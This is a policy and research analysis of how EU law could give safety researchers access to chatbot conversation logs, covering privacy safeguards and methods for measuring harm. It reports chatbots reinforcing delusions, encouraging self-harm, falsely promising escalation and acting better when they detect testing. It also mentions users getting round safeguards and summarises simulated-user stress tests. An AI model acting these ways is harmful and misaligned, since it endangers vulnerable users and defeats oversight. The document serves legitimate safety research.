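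Some chatbot harms fit the four groups of risk in Article 34(1) much better than others, and harms to health and well-being fit best. The provision covers serious consequences for a person's well-being, even if the harm happens in private. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a New York Times investigation of an emotionally vulnerable man whose delusions ChatGPT reinforced. The chatbot encouraged him to stop taking his prescribed medication and to use more ketamine. The Commission also named risks to minors and well-being among those that ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox must assess.

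Discrimination fits well under fundamental rights. A chatbot could, for example, advise women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same experience. To find this pattern, a researcher would need many comparable conversations and some information about each user's sex, so the study would have to collect more personal data than a study of self-harm.

Chat logs would be more useful for studying some harms to elections and civic debate than others. If ChatGPT gave thousands of voters the wrong registration deadline, researchers could count the errors in the logs. Lorente and Gardhouse are more concerned about a gradual effect, in which people who get one coherent answer stop comparing sources. That might be a serious systemic risk, but chat logs would be weak evidence for it, because they don't record what people read elsewhere or how they form their opinions.

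The fit is poorest for the spread of illegal content. Users can sometimes get round ChatGPT's safeguards and obtain hate speech or instructions for fraud. Lorente and Gardhouse consider this comparable to the spread of illegal posts, because the chatbot is available on demand and tailors its answer to the user. But a chatbot has not disseminated a text in the ordinary sense if only the person who requested it reads it. Many of the replies that worry safety researchers are also legal, as may be the case when a chatbot agrees with someone's delusion.

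A few failures don't clearly fit the list, such as ChatGPT's false promise to Allan Brooks that it would escalate the conversation for review. Researchers could present the promise as a matter of consumer protection, which Article 34(1) includes among fundamental rights, or show that it prolonged a mental health crisis.

### What counts as data

A coordinator would also have to accept that prompts and replies are "data". Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word, although both take their definition of personal data from the GDPR. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined how companies interpret the word. It compared the legal texts with the data catalogues that companies have published since November 2025 and with ten submissions, covering 15 of 25 designated services, to the Commission's consultation of late 2024.

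Annabell found that platforms tend to narrow "data" to aggregated, anonymised figures in datasets they have defined beforehand. Booking.com and Amazon argued that the word should cover only quantitative datasets. X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta insisted that providers should not have to create new data for researchers, for example by building tools to log something they don't already record. In their catalogues, TikTok, Amazon and Temu mostly list things they can count, while the fashion retailer Zalando also includes tests of new features and documents about content moderation.

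If data meant only numbers, OpenAI could tell the Ghent team how many conversations its filters had flagged without having to release their text. X's objection would also rule out releasing the conversations. Meta's objection would not, because OpenAI already stores the conversations, but it could obstruct an in-house analysis, since the company would have to produce new labels and counts. None of these arguments binds a coordinator, but Annabell worries that companies' definitions could become the default anyway, which would disadvantage researchers who work with text and context instead of totals.

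Companies can find some support for withholding chat logs in the DSA's recitals, whose examples of data are mostly figures. The delegated act's list of examples is broader and open-ended, though it does not mention chat logs. Its closest example is an engagement history, since a chat log also records what a user did on a service and what the service showed them. Flagged conversations also resemble the archives of moderated content on the list.

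A coordinator could therefore reasonably read both texts as counting prompts and replies as data. Applicants would probably find it harder to show that they need the full conversations than to show that the conversations are data.

### Chatbots inside other services

A chatbot without its own designation can come under Article 40 if the company builds it into a designated service. In October 2025 the Commission indicated that large AI models could fall under the DSA in this way, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, supports this. Under its *Recital 118* (2024), providers of designated services must assess how the design of their algorithmic systems contributes to systemic risks, and must also consider misuse.

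Microsoft's Copilot in Bing is the clearest example of a chatbot embedded in a larger service. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* treats it as part of a search engine, Gemini as part of Google's services, and ChatGPT as a standalone application. PPC Land reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's recommender systems and Grok, the chatbot built into X. The Commission evidently did not require Grok to have 45 million users of its own before investigating it.

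Access can therefore depend on where someone opens the chatbot. Researchers could make a good case for access to conversations with Gemini inside Google Search, but the same exchange in the separate Gemini app would probably be unavailable unless the Commission designated the app too. Access to conversations with Meta's AI inside WhatsApp is doubtful because the Commission designated WhatsApp for Channels, its broadcast feature, and asking an assistant a question is not broadcasting.

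### Conversations outside Article 40

The table shows how the law probably applies to different kinds of conversation once OpenAI's duties begin.

| Where the conversation takes place | Likely position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with a web search | Covered |
| ChatGPT, without a web search | Disputed |
| A chatbot built into a designated service | Covered if it belongs to the part that the Commission designated |
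| A separate chatbot with web search but fewer than 45 million EU users | Outside |
| A companion app or other chatbot without web search | Outside, unless it qualifies as a very large online platform |
| Another company's product that uses a model through a programming interface | Outside, unless that product is part of a designated service |
| A model that someone runs on their own computer | Outside, and usually no provider holds a log |

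The threshold depends on a service's size, not on how dangerous its conversations are. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a US lawsuit alleging that Character.AI played a direct role in the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, who had formed an intense emotional and sexual relationship with one of its chatbots. Companion apps like this are for talking to invented characters, not for searching the web, so the reasoning that brought in ChatGPT would not cover them.

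A companion app might qualify as an online platform instead. Lorente and Gardhouse make this argument about custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users customize with their own instructions and can publish. Characters that users create and publish on a companion app are similar. But the app would still need 45 million monthly users in the EU. Even then, the Commission might cover the public gallery of characters but exclude private conversations with them, as it excluded WhatsApp's messages.

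Article 40 does not reach most business use. If a bank builds a customer-service bot on an OpenAI model, the customer is using the bank's service, even though OpenAI's computers may process every message. The same applies to a small therapy app that pays for access to a model. Researchers could not request the app's conversations with people in distress, even if the same model answers ChatGPT users. It is less clear whether Article 40 covers workplace subscriptions to ChatGPT, because the Commission named the service without distinguishing between plans.

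Designation can also end. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video platform, in May 2025, and the platform's extra duties lapsed four months later. A chatbot whose use fell below the threshold could lose its designation in the same way, possibly in the middle of a study.

Mast expects the Commission to designate more chatbots with comparable search functions once they pass 45 million users. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no other designations, and it appeared to have published no guidance on whether vetted access covers ChatGPT conversations that don't involve a search.

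## Whether the safeguards can protect people in chat logs

Even if Article 40 covers the Ghent team's 20,000 conversations, the GDPR still applies to everyone who handles them. Coimisiún na Meán can't make the final decision on whether they comply, because the European Commission's delegated act leaves that to the data protection authorities. Coimisiún na Meán may consult those authorities before it approves a project, but it doesn't have to.

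The national data protection authorities issue joint guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which finalised its guidelines on the DSA on 17 September 2026. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) covers advertising, recommender systems, the protection of minors and several other parts of the DSA, but has no section on researchers' access to data. Under the guidelines, a provider that identifies systemic risks will probably have to do a data protection impact assessment, and DSA regulators and data protection authorities must consult each other when their work overlaps. A coordinator can't determine from either point whether a university may read conversations about self-harm.

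The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, released for consultation in April 2026, are more useful.

### What the GDPR asks of OpenAI and the university

OpenAI's basis for disclosing the conversations is a legal obligation that covers only what is necessary to provide the data in the reasoned request, so it would not cover uploaded files that the team had not asked for. Under the EDPB's draft, a company that must pass on personal data for another body's research does not have to show that the research is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. OpenAI would therefore not have to show this even if a user objected that they wrote to ChatGPT for help and not for science.

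The university in Ghent can rely on a public-interest task as its own legal basis only if EU or national law gives it that task. The team in Toronto could not, because a public task under Canadian law doesn't count. It would probably rely on legitimate interest, which requires it to weigh the research against the interests of the people in the logs. The EDPB lets researchers give genuine science significant weight, but they must also consider what people reasonably expect. Few ChatGPT users would expect a foreign psychiatrist to read their conversations. The team could ask organisations that represent people who have self-harmed what they would consider acceptable.

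The extra rule for health data also covers what a reader could infer, so it can apply to a conversation that never names a diagnosis. The delegated act is supposed to provide OpenAI's justification for disclosing such data. The EDPB cites the relevant recital in a footnote but adds that it has not reviewed the laws it lists there. A law that lifts the ban on using health data must provide specific measures to protect people, but the delegated act leaves many of those measures for the coordinator to decide case by case. A user challenging a disclosure could argue that this is too open-ended. The argument would be stronger if the coordinator had let the researchers download the text than if it had required a secure environment.

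The Ghent team must find an EU or national law that allows its research on health data. The EDPB's non-exhaustive list of examples includes laws in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden, but none in Belgium, so the university's lawyers would have to find the right provision themselves. Member states can also add conditions for health data, so a team in Berlin might face different rules for the same conversations. If no law permits the research, the team would need explicit consent, which would turn the project into a data donation study.

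The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for research. Researchers may keep data after a project ends so that others can verify the results, although the end date in a reasoned request could mean that no data is left for this. They may also refuse to erase someone's data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one conversation from 20,000 would rarely have that effect, so the Ghent team should expect to honour most erasure requests from individuals.

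OpenAI would normally have to tell users before passing on their conversations, and the university would have to explain its own use of them. The GDPR excuses researchers from notifying people if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, which might apply to the university because it would hold codes instead of addresses. But OpenAI can contact its account holders, and the EDPB considers it good practice for the two organisations to arrange the notice together. A personal message could cause harm, for example if a parent saw on a shared tablet that OpenAI had shared their teenager's conversations about self-harm. A general notice to all EU users, with a link to a page about the study, would be safer. The notice couldn't change what people had written, because the team wants past conversations.

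The impact assessment should cover more than privacy. The EDPB asks researchers to consider stigma, discrimination and effects on relatives and friends, and to plan how they would tell people about medical findings. The Ghent team would also have to decide what to do if a conversation suggests that its writer is still in danger. The team wouldn't know who the person was, and the delegated act sets up no channel for passing on a warning. The university and OpenAI could agree in advance that researchers would report the conversation's code and OpenAI would decide whether to contact the user. The warning might still come too late, because the conversations would be several months old.

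The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend both the GDPR and the EU's directive on confidential communications. The EDPB's draft already cites the Omnibus's passages on compatible purposes and on informing people indirectly, so those changes would make little difference to the Ghent team. The Omnibus was still a proposal in April 2026, so it had not changed anyone's duties.

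### Whether a conversation with a machine is a confidential communication

EU law protects the confidentiality of communications separately from personal data. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from intercepting or storing communications on public networks without consent, unless a law authorises it. If the directive protected ChatGPT conversations as it protects private messages, Article 40 would need to override it clearly, but the article doesn't mention communications.

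The directive probably doesn't protect an ordinary chat from disclosure by OpenAI. The EU's 2018 telecoms code defines a messaging service as one that lets people exchange information with recipients they choose. When someone writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives the message instead of carrying it to another person. The directive would stop an internet provider from reading the message on its way to OpenAI, but it doesn't generally stop a recipient from keeping a message or passing it on.

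Group chats are a harder case because they look much more like messaging. Since November 2025, ChatGPT has let several people write to each other and to the chatbot in one conversation. The Ghent team could avoid the problem by excluding these conversations from its request.

### Why removing names isn't enough

OpenAI might try to avoid the GDPR questions by anonymising the conversations first. In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidance on this, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Data are anonymous if the likelihood of identifying anyone is insignificant in practice. The same data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. For example, a hospital may be able to identify the patients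 in a set of records when an independent research institute that receives extracts cannot.

On this basis, OpenAI could argue that conversations without names were anonymous to the team, although OpenAI could trace them to accounts. Even if that argument succeeded, the ruling would require OpenAI to inform users of who had received their data. But the argument is hard to sustain for free text, because people describe themselves in ways that no list of identifiers can cover.

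In an invented conversation with no name, email address or account number, a woman tells ChatGPT that she teaches at a secondary school in a Belgian town of 30,000 people. She has had myasthenia gravis, a rare disease that weakens the muscles, for six years, and her husband died in April. She can't sleep, and some nights she hopes she won't wake up. ChatGPT suggests a high dose of magnesium to help her sleep.

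| What a reader knows | How many people fit, on invented but plausible figures |
|---|---|
| She lives in the town | At most 30,000 |
| She is a woman who teaches at a secondary school there | About 100 |
| She also has myasthenia gravis, which affects roughly 1 person in 5,000 | Almost certainly 1 |
| Or, without the disease: she also lost her husband in April | Probably 1 |

The chance that any of the other 99 teachers has the disease is about 2%. A colleague who knew about the illness would recognise her immediately. A stranger could identify her by comparing the schools' staff pages with death notices from April, and would then learn about her illness and suicidal thoughts.

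OpenAI could remove all four details. The researchers would then see a chatbot recommending a mineral supplement to someone who sleeps badly, which looks harmless. But her disease makes the advice dangerous, because magnesium can worsen the muscle weakness of myasthenia gravis. Her bereavement affects how seriously ChatGPT should have taken her remark about not waking up.

A careful editor would delete the job, change the town to "Belgium" and "April" to "recently", and keep the disease. Belgium would have about 2,400 people with myasthenia gravis, and perhaps a few dozen of them would have lost a spouse recently. She would be much harder to find, although her sister might still recognise her. But the editor has to know which detail makes the reply harmful before the researchers have seen it. Software that removed every disease would hide dangerous medical advice, while software that kept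 every disease would have to catch every town and job, including those that people only hint at.

If the software succeeded with 99.5% of the sample, the other 100 conversations would still identify someone. Under the EDPB's draft, the whole dataset would then count as personal data unless the team handled those 100 separately. A contractual promise not to re-identify anyone wouldn't change this by itself, because the EDPB does not treat such a promise as a legal prohibition. OpenAI can realistically deliver pseudonymised data at best, so the GDPR would apply throughout the study.

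### Relatives, colleagues and children

A longer version of the teacher's conversation might mention her doctor, her head teacher and her son's drinking. OpenAI has no way to notify these people, and they can't ask it to remove a conversation they don't know about. The GDPR doesn't protect her husband, because it doesn't apply to the dead.

Accusations are especially sensitive. If the teacher wrote that a colleague had assaulted her, the log would contain an untested criminal allegation that the colleague had no chance to answer. The GDPR separately restricts data about criminal offences, which researchers can use only with legal authorisation or under official supervision. OpenAI could replace the colleague's name with "colleague", which would usually leave enough for researchers to judge the chatbot's reply. But anyone who recognised the teacher could probably work out who the colleague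 was.

Children's conversations are among the most important to study, but they can be very hard to anonymise. A fourteen-year-old may mention a school, a class and a best friend, and many of the people who could recognise the child see them every day. Researchers still need some indication of age, because a reply that would suit an adult may be wrong for a child. A coordinator could require that the data give ages only in broad bands and no location smaller than a country.

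OpenAI may not have kept users' ages. The EDPB advises online platforms not to store a user's estimated age or age range permanently on the basis of the DSA's child-protection article alone. That article does not apply to search engines as such, but a company that followed the same principle might have no age label for older conversations. This protection for children's privacy would then make it harder to study how a chatbot treats children.

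### AOL, Google and the New York Times case

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people for researchers. It replaced each username with a number, so each person's searches were still linked. Within days, New York Times reporters traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but others had already copied it.

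The AOL case is strong evidence that replacing names with numbers doesn't hide people's identities, and chats usually reveal more than searches. It is weaker evidence against vetted access, because AOL let anyone download the file. A secure environment would have kept the searches off the public internet, though an approved reader could still have identified Arnold from them. Safety researchers who follow users over several weeks would also need a code that links each person's activity over time, which is what exposed Arnold.

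The EU is now trying to make search data safe enough to share between companies. Under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the market power of the largest technology companies, Google must share search data with rival search engines and anonymise any personal data. Google at first released only searches that signed-in users had made at least 30 times worldwide in 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a rival, complained that this removed more than 99% of distinct searches, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026). In April 2026 the Commission proposed a different method:

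1. Google removes direct identifiers and precise times.
2. It splits each search into parts, such as a name or a place, and discards the search if too few people have used one of them. The threshold is 50 signed-in users over 13 months.
3. It discards unusually long searches, using a limit set for each language at the length that 95% of searches stay within.
4. It makes the location and device type less specific until at least 50 users share them.
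5. It groups related searches into short sessions, so that recipients can't follow a person for long.

This method would not work for the teacher's conversation. The length limit would discard almost any message in which someone explains their situation. Without that limit, the second step could let through her job, town and disease, because many people search for each of them. The proposal is good at removing names but can miss combinations of ordinary details. In an example from Wolters Kluwer, "best cardiologist Amsterdam 2024" passes because every part is common, while a search that includes the name John Smith could fail.

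In April Google complained of "dangerously ineffective privacy protections", according to MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’*. Google has a commercial reason to resist, since the data would help its competitors, but Wolters Kluwer also warned that a company with enough other data could undo the anonymisation. The Commission adopted its final measures on 16 July 2026. In its information for applicants, Google says that recipients will get personal data and that the measures rely on recipients to keep it separate from their other data. Recipients must also control and log access, and have independent auditors check their systems before receiving the full dataset and regularly afterwards.

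The April proposal was stricter than the rules for vetted researchers in two respects. It prohibited recipients from linking the searches with other datasets, whereas the delegated act is meant to make it easier for researchers to combine data from different sources. The delegated act also lets the operator of a secure processing environment monitor its own safeguards, without requiring an outside audit. A coordinator can set legal and technical conditions for access, and should use that power to ban linking chat logs with other datasets and to require an outside audit.

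The US order that made OpenAI hand over 20 million conversations in The New York Times's lawsuit is a closer comparison, because it concerns chat logs. Along with de-identification, the court took into account that the sample was a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, and that a protective order restricted who could see the sample and for what purpose. The protective order also stops outsiders from testing the de-identification, so the case can't show how well it worked.

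The Ghent team's sample would be a thousandth of the size, but every conversation in it would come from someone whose words had set off a self-harm filter, so the average conversation would be far more sensitive.

### What each safeguard would do

Vetting keeps out companies looking for commercial data and applicants who can't protect what they receive. It does little to stop an honest researcher from recognising a neighbour, but the team can make that unlikely by sampling from a large population. Suppose each of the three researchers knows 1,000 ChatGPT users and reads 1,000 conversations, each by a different person, drawn at random from the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function. The chance that any of them would come across someone they knew is about 2%. If they drew the conversations only from Belgium, and Belgium had six million users, the chance would rise to nearly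 40%. The team should therefore sample the whole EU, and its members could avoid reading conversations from their own country.

The purpose limit should deter academics from reusing the conversations for something else, such as training a model, because they could lose their access and their reputation. It does not protect the data from a court or police force that can demand it under another law.

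Minimisation reduces every risk, because researchers can't leak conversations they never received. The team can cut the number of conversations or the detail in each one. Cutting the number makes the results less precise, by an amount researchers can calculate in advance. If they cut too much detail, they may mistake a dangerous reply for a harmless one and never find out. It would therefore be better to read fewer conversations with more of their context, using in-house analysis to help choose them.

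A secure processing environment is the best protection against another AOL, but a researcher can still remember what they read or photograph the screen.

Someone also has to check what leaves the environment. The delegated act requires the operator to minimise unauthorised removal of data, but it doesn't describe how to check research results. Normally a person outside the team would review each table and might block any count below ten. Even then, comparing tables can reveal a person. If one table showed 31 conversations about a rare disease and another showed 30 after leaving out teachers, readers could tell that exactly one teacher had written about it. Differential privacy can prevent such deductions, but it makes the figures less exact. Quotations are riskier than counts, because a friend might recognise a story even if the researchers changed the names.

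The coordinator's power to withdraw access is more useful as a deterrent than as a remedy. Withdrawing access stops researchers from reading more conversations, but it can't recover stolen files or make anyone forget what they have already read. The coordinator also has to learn about the misuse before it can act.

Together, these safeguards would make a mass leak unlikely and give researchers strong reasons not to misuse the data. But the teacher would still have no say in whether three strangers read about her husband's death.

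### Letting users opt out

The delegated act doesn't give users a way to opt out. The GDPR gives people a right to object to the use of their data, but not when a company is meeting a legal obligation. The teacher could therefore object to the university's use of her conversation, but not to OpenAI's disclosure of it. The university could reject her objection if it needed the data for a task in the public interest. The EDPB suggests an unconditional right to object as an extra safeguard, and a coordinator could require one in the terms of access.

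Users who opt out of having OpenAI train its models on their conversations wouldn't be opting out of research access, because the duty to disclose doesn't depend on that setting. Many users have already opted out of training, and some may assume that this also blocks researchers. OpenAI could treat the setting as an opt-out from research too, but this would also exclude people who objected only to training.

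An opt-out would distort the sample if people who had received harmful replies used it more often. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 conversations contain a harmful reply, and 40% of the people in those conversations opt out, compared with 10% of everyone else. The researchers would find harmful replies in 60 of the remaining 17,970 conversations, a rate of 0.33% instead of the true 0.5%.

OpenAI could report how many people had opted out and what kinds of flags their conversations had. This would show the size of the gap, but not how many harmful replies were in it. The 60 replies would still be a reliable minimum, and enough to show that the chatbot had a problem. They would not be reliable for comparing two versions of the model, because the share of people opting out could change between them.

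## What safety researchers can learn from chat logs

Researchers need different things from a company depending on their question. An opt-out that distorted the Ghent team's rates would matter less if the team only wanted to see how harmful conversations unfold. Researchers can answer some questions with test accounts, without any logs.

| Question | Data that could answer it |
|---|---|
| How common is a harmful reply? | Counts from a large random sample, with enough transcripts to check them |
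| How does harm build up? | Whole conversations and, for some users, their full history |
| Did a fix work? | Comparable samples from before and after, or test accounts if the feature is simple |
| Did the chatbot cause the harm? | Full histories linked to users' health over time, with a comparison group |

### How common a harm is

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated how many users and messages show signs of three problems, and how much less often an updated model gave replies that fell short of the company's guidelines.

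| Sign of | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in substandard replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

The two suicide rates measure slightly different things, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs for users but included implicit ones for messages.

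If 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is 1.2 million people, as Platformer calculated. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rate, about 1.35 million of them would show these signs. That May, OpenAI described further safety changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) but gave no new rate.

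These rates describe users' distress and don't show how often ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI reported that substandard replies fell by 65% but didn't say how common they had been. The fall could have been from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply, there would still be 42,000 substandard replies a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

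To produce the figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a warning sign or a good reply, and outside clinicians reviewed its definitions. It calls the rates its best current estimates and warns that they may change significantly. It also accepts some false alarms so that its detection system catches enough real cases. Even the clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

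To check the figures, an outsider would need some of the conversations, the full guides, the sampling method and the detector's error rates. The announcement includes none of these.

Companies can miss harms they aren't looking for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI at first missed the scale of disturbing conversations. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. With access to stored conversations, outside researchers could have looked for those signs.

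### Why someone has to read the transcripts

Suppose a company searches 250,000 conversations, about as many as each group had in Anthropic's pilot, for a harm that occurs in 0.15% of them. Its detector catches 90% of the harmful conversations (90% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (99% specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 338 | 37 | 375 |
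| Harmless | 2,496 | 247,129 | 249,625 |
| Total | 2,834 | 247,166 | 250,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by more than 600 to one. If the company reported the share of conversations it flagged as the rate of harmful conversations, it would report 1.1%, when the true rate is 0.15%.

If the company knew the detector's error rates exactly, it could correct the total without reading anything:

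true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the right specificity, this formula gives 375 harmful conversations. If the company thought the specificity was 98.9%, the formula would give 94 from the same flags, and at 99.1% it would give 655. Few companies could know a detector's specificity that precisely unless people had read a great many real conversations.

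Reading the flagged conversations is more reliable. If researchers read a random sample of 400 and found 12% harmful, they could estimate that about 250 to 420 of all the flagged conversations were harmful. At five minutes each, one full-time reader could get through all 2,834 in about six weeks.

The 37 missed conversations are about one in 6,700 of those the detector didn't flag, so a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 14% chance of containing any. Researchers would do better to read conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold, although this wouldn't reveal harms that the detector failed to recognise at all.

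A stricter detector can produce far fewer false alarms. Moore and colleagues set a high threshold for suicidal messages, and 69 of the 81 messages their model marked were in fact suicidal. They expected a higher threshold to miss more cases. A company that wants to help people in danger may prefer to miss fewer cases and accept more false alarms, but then its staff have much more to read. At 100 million conversations a day, the detector in the example would raise more than a million flags daily. That may be part of why the small OpenAI team described by the Pulitzer Center can't keep up.

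Minimum group sizes can also hide a rare harm after the detector has found it. If the chatbot told someone with epilepsy to stop taking their medication in 12 of the 338 correctly flagged conversations, an in-house analysis with a minimum group size of 50 would drop those conversations or merge them into a harmless-sounding group such as "questions about medicines". The company would need to process more than a million conversations before the group was large enough to report. Researchers in a secure processing environment could read the 12 conversations and publish the finding without including details of any user.

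### How harm builds up

Moore and colleagues studied "delusional spirals", in which long exchanges with a chatbot create or strengthen a user's false beliefs. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they asked people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically to upload their logs. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people with such experiences, supplied more logs after removing identifying details.

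The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusion. This left 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users, an average of more than 20,000 messages per user. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model.

After reading samples of the logs, the team developed 28 codes, or labels for kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash processed every message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. The researchers checked 560 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 78%. Agreement varied widely between codes and was barely better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

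Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side.

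When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The paper is inconsistent about how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, giving a third of cases in two places and 17% in another.

Because everyone in the sample had delusions and had come forward, the study can't show how common delusional spirals are. It also has no comparison group, and chatbots may flatter many users who never lose touch with reality. If so, flattery alone would be a poor warning sign. Only four participants gave demographic details, and all four were between 30 and 55, so the study provides little evidence about teenagers.

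With vetted access, the Ghent team could make the missing comparison by applying the same 28 codes to a random sample of users who had equally long conversations with ChatGPT. Linking a user's conversations makes that user easier to identify, so requesting full histories for a few hundred users would be safer than requesting them for 20,000.

OpenAI's May 2026 changes also support the case for full histories. The company found that some warning signs become clear only across separate conversations, so a model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations. ChatGPT uses them when it detects a serious risk, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. A researcher who later read one conversation without the summaries of earlier ones might not understand why ChatGPT had suddenly become cautious.

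### Whether a fix worked

OpenAI tested its October 2025 update in several ways, with quite different results. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, it estimated that substandard replies fell by 65% in real use. In an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of replies that met its guidelines rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies.

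All three results could be right, because OpenAI chose test conversations in which models were likely to fail, and the clinicians compared the update with a different model. But only the first figure describes real use, and outsiders can't check it without access to the conversations.

OpenAI reported only internal test results for the May 2026 changes. In those tests, the rate of safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm rose by 50%, but the company didn't give the starting rate. The rate could have risen from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

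Comparing logs from before and after a product change can mislead researchers. OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so those models would handle more of the hardest cases and could look worse in the logs than they were. It also expanded access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks. Outside researchers would need to know when each change took effect and which users it reached.

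Whether researchers can detect an improvement also depends on its size. The Ghent team could take half of its 20,000 conversations from before a fix and half from after. If the fix halved the rate of harmful replies, the team would expect to find about 50 before and 25 after, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If the fix cut the rate by a fifth, the team would expect about 50 and 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

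Some safeguards are simple enough to test with invented accounts. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. OpenAI had promised to notify parents of dangerous chats. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, and received no alerts about these conversations. This is strong evidence that the alert system failed when it should have worked, but only OpenAI's records could show how often it missed real teenagers in danger or alarmed parents without reason.

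### What invented users can show

Researchers can test a chatbot's replies on a larger scale by having another AI model play the user. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested six products this way, including two companion apps. They invented six people, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, and wrote two versions of each, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a plan for suicide. Each version had ten 20-turn conversations with each chatbot. They tested three Character.AI characters separately, which brought the total to 960 conversations.

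Another model, GPT-5.4, flagged harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that the person's situation was hopeless, taking the place of professional care or giving information about methods. Liao and colleagues classed a conversation as high-intensity if it had at least five of these flags.

| Chatbot | High-intensity conversations |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
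| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Chatbots could recognise a risk and still reply unsafely. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still had a high-intensity rate of 82.5%. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude were flagged for harm at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

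Liao and colleagues needed no permission from the companies and exposed no real users. Their method also works on companion apps, which Article 40 probably doesn't cover. They tested every chatbot with the same invented people, so their comparison between products is probably fairer than one based on logs, which come from different users for each product.

The exact percentages are less dependable. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but not the labels GPT-5.4 gave to particular conversations. GPT-5.4 may also have judged GPT-5.5 differently because OpenAI made both. Liao and colleagues recommend repeating the work with other judges.

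Every invented user was suicidal, so the results don't show how often real users receive harmful replies. A twenty-turn conversation can't reproduce the months of attachment in some of the logs that Moore and colleagues read. The Center for Humane Technology points out that nobody can know how well a model imitates people in distress without comparing its conversations with many real ones. Chatbots can also increasingly tell when they are being tested, and behave better when they do. Researchers who study ordinary logs avoid this problem, because those conversations weren't tests.

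OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, anonymised information from real logs about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Transluce used this to make its invented users more realistic, then simulated more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide.

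Aggregate data, such as counts and descriptions of real conversations, may be most useful in safety research for helping researchers choose realistic situations to simulate. They can then read every simulated reply, but they would still need a sample of real transcripts to find out whether chatbots fail in the same ways with real people.

### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

A log records what the user and the chatbot wrote and in what order, but that rarely establishes cause. In the long conversations that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbots' affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have both written more and received more affection. Many of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate would have been in distress even without ChatGPT, since nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in any year, according to figures that Platformer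 cites.

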